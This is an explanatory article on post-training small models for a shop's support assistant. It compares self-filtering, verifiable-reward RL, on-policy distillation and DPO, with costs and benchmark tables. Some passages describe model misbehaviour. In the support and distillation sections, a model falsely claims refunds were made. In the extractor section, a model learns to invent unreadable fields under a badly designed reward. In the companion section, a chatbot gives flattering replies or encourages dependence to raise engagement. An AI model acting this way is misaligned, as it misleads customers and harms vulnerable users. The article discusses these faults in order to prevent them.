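If each reply has a 70% chance of being good, four samples will include at least one good reply 99% of the time, but if the chance is 5%, 16 samples will include one only 56% of the time. The shop could write a program that discards every reply claiming a refund that isn't in the order record, then train the model on the rest. In theory, the trained model would produce the same mix of replies as before, without the false refund claims.

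Training a model on its own text can harm it. When Thinking Machines ran SFT on Qwen3 32B using the model's own unfiltered answers, the model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. Each small batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, and the company suspects that the resulting errors build up. The benefit of filtering has to outweigh this damage, so the team should rerun its regression tests.

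Reinforcement learning does not need preference labels if a program can check the model's answers and reward the correct ones. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists code, mathematics and structured extraction as suitable tasks. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reasoning stage that used only 3,995 problems, chosen to be as hard as possible while still learnable. Over 170 training steps, the largest Qwen3 model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1. That model has 235 billion parameters, so a small model may gain less from the same problems. For the shop, programmatic checks would suit tickets but not tone.

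### How on-policy distillation works

Distillation is the strongest alternative to preference tuning, because it can teach style and judgement as well as skills with one right answer. In its simplest form, a larger model (the teacher) writes answers and a smaller one (the student) learns from them through SFT. But the student trains only on the teacher's text, so it isn't trained to continue after its own early mistakes. It may also copy the teacher's confident style without its accuracy.

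On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text:

1. The student writes a reply to a customer's message.
2. The teacher reads the reply and calculates the probability it would have given each token. It doesn't write a reply of its own.
3. The software gives each token a score, log π_teacher − log π_student.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

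For example, the two models might give these probabilities to the word that follows "I've":

| Next word | Student | Teacher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refunded" | 0.40 | 0.01 | −3.7 |
| "opened" | 0.30 | 0.80 | +1.0 |

If the student writes "refunded", that word gets a large penalty. The words "your $49" get almost none, because the teacher would also be likely to write them after "refunded". Thinking Machines shows the same effect with a puzzle about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, which a 4-billion-parameter student treated as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalized the phrases that started the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which followed from them. A preference label or reward-model score covers the whole reply, so it doesn't show where the mistake is.

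The negative of the score, averaged over the student's text, estimates the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. On-policy distillation is therefore close to RLHF without the reward and with the teacher as the reference model. Thinking Machines says that implementing on-policy distillation can take a one-line change to existing reinforcement learning code.

### What distillation costs and achieves

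*Qwen3 Technical Report* compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model. Both runs started from the same version of the model, which had already been trained on answers from teacher models, and both used only math and coding problems.

| Test | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
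| MATH500 (mathematics) | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU-hours | | 17,920 | 1,800 |

At $3.99 per GPU-hour, reinforcement learning would cost about $71,500 and distillation $7,200, provided a good teacher already exists. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into finding a strategy that works, whereas distillation copies one that the teacher has already learned. Thinking Machines tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, then using the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning.

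Thinking Machines also compared on-policy distillation with more SFT. Distillation raised a model's AIME 2024 score from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. The company estimates that SFT would need 9 to 30 times as much computing to reach the same score. The lower figure applies when someone has already published suitable teacher answers, and the higher one when the team has to generate them. The SFT estimate is an extrapolation, and the company sells a service for this kind of training.

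Thinking Machines' experiment with a company assistant is closer to product work. The lab trained Qwen3 8B on internal documents, which taught the model about the company but damaged its ability to follow instructions. The lab then used the original Qwen3 8B as the teacher to restore that ability.

| Model | Questions about the company | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 8B | 18% | 85% |
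| After training on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same model after distillation from the original | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered most of the lost ability without erasing the new knowledge. It needed no larger model and no preference labels. The same method might restore refusals that SFT has weakened, since the original model still has them, but this experiment didn't test refusals.

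### Does the student need to keep writing new answers?

Zhao, Fu and colleagues tested a simpler method in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026). The student writes one answer to each prompt before training starts, the teacher scores those answers once, and training reuses them. The software still recalculates the student's probabilities at every step, so a token's score shrinks as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's.

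This method outperformed on-policy distillation for 14 of 17 student-teacher pairs, with up to 13.6 points higher accuracy and up to 11.4 times faster training. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned from a 30-billion-parameter teacher, this method raised its average score on four mathematics tests from 18.3 to 57.4, compared with 44.9 for on-policy distillation.

The better method depended on how similar the student and teacher were at the start. Zhao and colleagues measured how many of the student's 64 most likely next tokens were also among the teacher's top 64. Fixed answers usually had the largest advantage when this overlap was low. At 89% overlap, the two methods performed equally well. When the models differ greatly, the student's new answers tend to become longer and drift into text the teacher would rarely write, where the teacher's scores are less useful.

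Online DPO benefited from fresh answers, whereas these mathematics results favored fixed ones. That accuracy advantage may disappear for the shop, because most of the mathematics answers could run to thousands of tokens, while a support reply of 50 tokens gives the student little room to drift. Fixed answers would still be simpler, because the teacher runs only once, but they require a student that already follows instructions. With an untuned base model, they did worse than on-policy distillation.

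### Small models without a preference stage

Two recent small models went from SFT to distillation without preference tuning. In *Revealing the Power of Post-Training for Small Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, Rang, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained one of them, a 1-billion-parameter model at Huawei, on its own saved answers, with a larger model as the teacher. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 56.3 after SFT to 63.4, and its IFEval score from 56.4 to 62.7. They didn't try DPO on the same model or test open-ended chat, so the result shows that distillation can work well, but not that it beats preference tuning for support replies.

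In *IronLLM*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe a 654-million-parameter model from the electric-car maker Xpeng. They trained five specialist models, one each for mathematics, coding, following instructions, multiple-choice questions and open-ended questions. They then trained one student model to learn from all five, with extra rewards from programs that checked its answers. The student had no preference stage of its own, but the specialist for open-ended questions had been trained against a reward model of human preferences.

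The larger Qwen3 models were also trained with a human-preference reward model before they taught the smaller ones. In both projects, the small model benefited from preference training through its teacher. A product team can do the same for general qualities such as clarity and politeness, because the teacher's developer has already paid for the preference labels. For a rule specific to the team's own company, this works only if the teacher follows the rule when it appears in the prompt.

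### When a teacher won't do

The teacher must already behave as the team wants. If 10% of its replies contain a false claim about a refund, successful distillation will bring the student's rate close to 10% as well. Before training, the shop should give the teacher the full policy and have staff read 200 of its replies to difficult messages. At a minute per reply, the reading takes a little over three hours. The teacher's prompt can include detailed instructions and worked examples, so that the student learns the resulting behavior without needing them in its own prompt.

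Scoring each token also requires access to the teacher's probabilities. A hosted model that returns only text can supply SFT examples but can't score the student's replies. The method is simplest when both models split text into the same tokens, as they did in Rang and colleagues' work. A 32-billion-parameter teacher needs 64 GB of memory for its weights at 16 bits each, so the shop would need to rent a larger GPU for a short time.

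The teacher's licence must also allow the team to train another model on the teacher's outputs. A licence may forbid this even if the weights can be downloaded, and the terms of hosted models may too, especially for competing products. The team should check before generating any data, because removing the teacher's influence later means retraining the student.

### Where to train in late 2026

OpenAI's fine-tuning service is no longer a practical choice for a new project. OpenAI closed it to new users in May 2026, and in July to customers who hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Other existing customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, but OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 mini and all its fine-tuned versions eight days later.

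Other managed services still offer DPO. AWS supports it for open models including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. AWS also offers reinforcement learning with programmatic checks or AI feedback. Microsoft lists DPO beside SFT and reinforcement learning, and published a guide to running it in February (Microsoft, 2026). Google Cloud offers preference tuning for its own Gemini models, which wouldn't help a team that wants to keep the weights.

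Together AI seems a particularly good match for the shop's plan. Its *Preference fine-tuning* recommends DPO for refining a model that already works and for reducing specific faults. The service offers an extra SFT term and the SimPO loss as settings. It also reports separate log-probabilities for the preferred and non-preferred replies, which the team needs to notice likelihood displacement.

None of these services' descriptions mentions a complete InstructGPT-style pipeline with the team's own reward model and PPO. A team that wants one is more likely to use open-source software. Hugging Face's TRL library supports SFT, DPO and several kinds of reinforcement learning. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes another open tool, which can combine a teacher's scores with rewards in GRPO or PPO. In its first test, a 35-billion-parameter model learned from a teacher to reason more briefly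 and kept its performance, although the training had no task reward.

Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, lies between the two because the team writes the training loop but the company supplies the GPUs. In *Tinker Model Pricing*, Huynh (2026) gives a price of $0.44 per million training tokens for Qwen3 8B and estimates that small models cost two to four times as much to train there as on rented GPUs. Huynh's employer sells GPU computing, so that estimate may be high. For a dataset as small as the shop's, the difference would be a few dollars.

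### When preference tuning pays

A team has a good case for preference tuning if most of these conditions hold:

1. The fault persists after the team has improved the prompt and trained on good SFT examples.
2. People can rank replies more easily than they can write a perfect one.
3. Two people usually choose the same reply when they label a pair separately.
4. The product has enough traffic, or the fault does enough harm, to repay the cost.
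5. The team has tests that can show whether the fault has become rarer and whether anything else has got worse.

The third and fifth conditions matter most. If staff disagree about what a good reply is, DPO has no consistent preference to learn. Without tests, the team can't tell an improvement from a change in style. The second condition is more flexible. Staff can easily write "I've opened a refund request", but preference pairs may still help if the model keeps making the false claim after SFT on correct replies.

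The table applies these conditions to the support assistant, an extractor that reads scanned return forms and fills in a database, and a companion chatbot.

| Condition | Support assistant | Form-filling extractor | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault after good SFT | Possible false refund claims | Wrong or invented fields | Dull, repetitive or flattering replies |
| Ranking easier than writing | For tone, but less so for refunds | No | Yes |
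| Labels agree | On policy, less on tone | Almost always | Often not |
| Traffic or harm | Depends on volume, except for card fraud | Depends on volume | Potentially serious harm |
| Tests | Policy and order records | Correct values for each field | Difficult, because effects may take months |
| Best next step | Cheaper fixes, then a small DPO run | SFT, then programmatic checks | DPO with trained labellers and safety limits |

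### The support assistant

The shop should first improve the prompt, clean its SFT conversations and add a program that blocks the model's claims about refunds when the order record doesn't support them. The program protects customers immediately, and the team can use its log to count how often the model still makes the mistake. If the mistake remains common, the team can test a larger open model on the same messages and, if it handles them well and the licence allows, distil from it.

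DPO is the next step for faults that remain. The shop can begin with 500 pairs, which cost $1,000 to label at the earlier rates, and stop if DPO does no better than SFT on the same corrections. At 2,000 conversations a day, the savings could repay the full plan within a year. At 200 a day, they probably wouldn't, and the shop would do better to send difficult refund messages to staff.

Requests involving stolen cards are different because a single reply that helps a thief could cost more than weeks of labelling. If the starting model fails its safety tests, preference pairs that cover fraud and harmless requests that resemble it can be worthwhile even for a small shop. RLHF with PPO is hard to justify at either volume, since the shop could use the extra engineering time to improve its pairs.

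### The form-filling extractor

The extractor doesn't need preference pairs, because each field has a correct value that staff can write down. The team should spend its labelling budget on more forms, particularly those with poor handwriting or missing information. Software can guarantee a valid output format by allowing only tokens that fit the database's structure.

When a model fills in forms, small improvements in per-field accuracy matter. If a form has eight fields and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes 85% of forms without an error, assuming the mistakes are independent. At 99.5% per field, it completes 96%. When adding SFT examples no longer helps, reinforcement learning can reward correct fields directly.

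The team has to design that reward carefully. If a correct value earns 1 point and both a blank and a wrong value earn 0, guessing never lowers the score, so the model will learn to invent dates it can't read. If a wrong value instead loses 4 points, a guess raises the expected score only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right. The team can then send the blank fields to staff.

### The companion chatbot

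The companion chatbot has the strongest technical case for preference tuning and the greatest risk. Many people can say which of two replies to a lonely user is warmer or more interesting, even though few could write the ideal reply themselves. Nie and colleagues' experience with Meta's character chatbots suggests that repeated comparisons by trained annotators can make such a product more engaging.

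More engagement isn't always good for the user, though. A reply that discourages someone from seeing friends might keep them talking longer. The team should therefore ask labellers separately which reply is better company and whether either could harm the user, and it should reject any harmful reply, however engaging. It should also keep reactions and conversation length out of the reward, for the reasons Meta's and OpenAI's experiences made clear.

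Labellers will agree less often than they do about refunds, because people like different kinds of company. The team can leave out pairs that labellers disagree on and let users choose a style through a setting in the prompt. A teacher model can supply general conversational skill, but the team has to check it for flattery and encouragement of dependence before distilling from it. If the team can't test for these harms, including among vulnerable users, it shouldn't train the chatbot to be more engaging, even if it can afford the labels.
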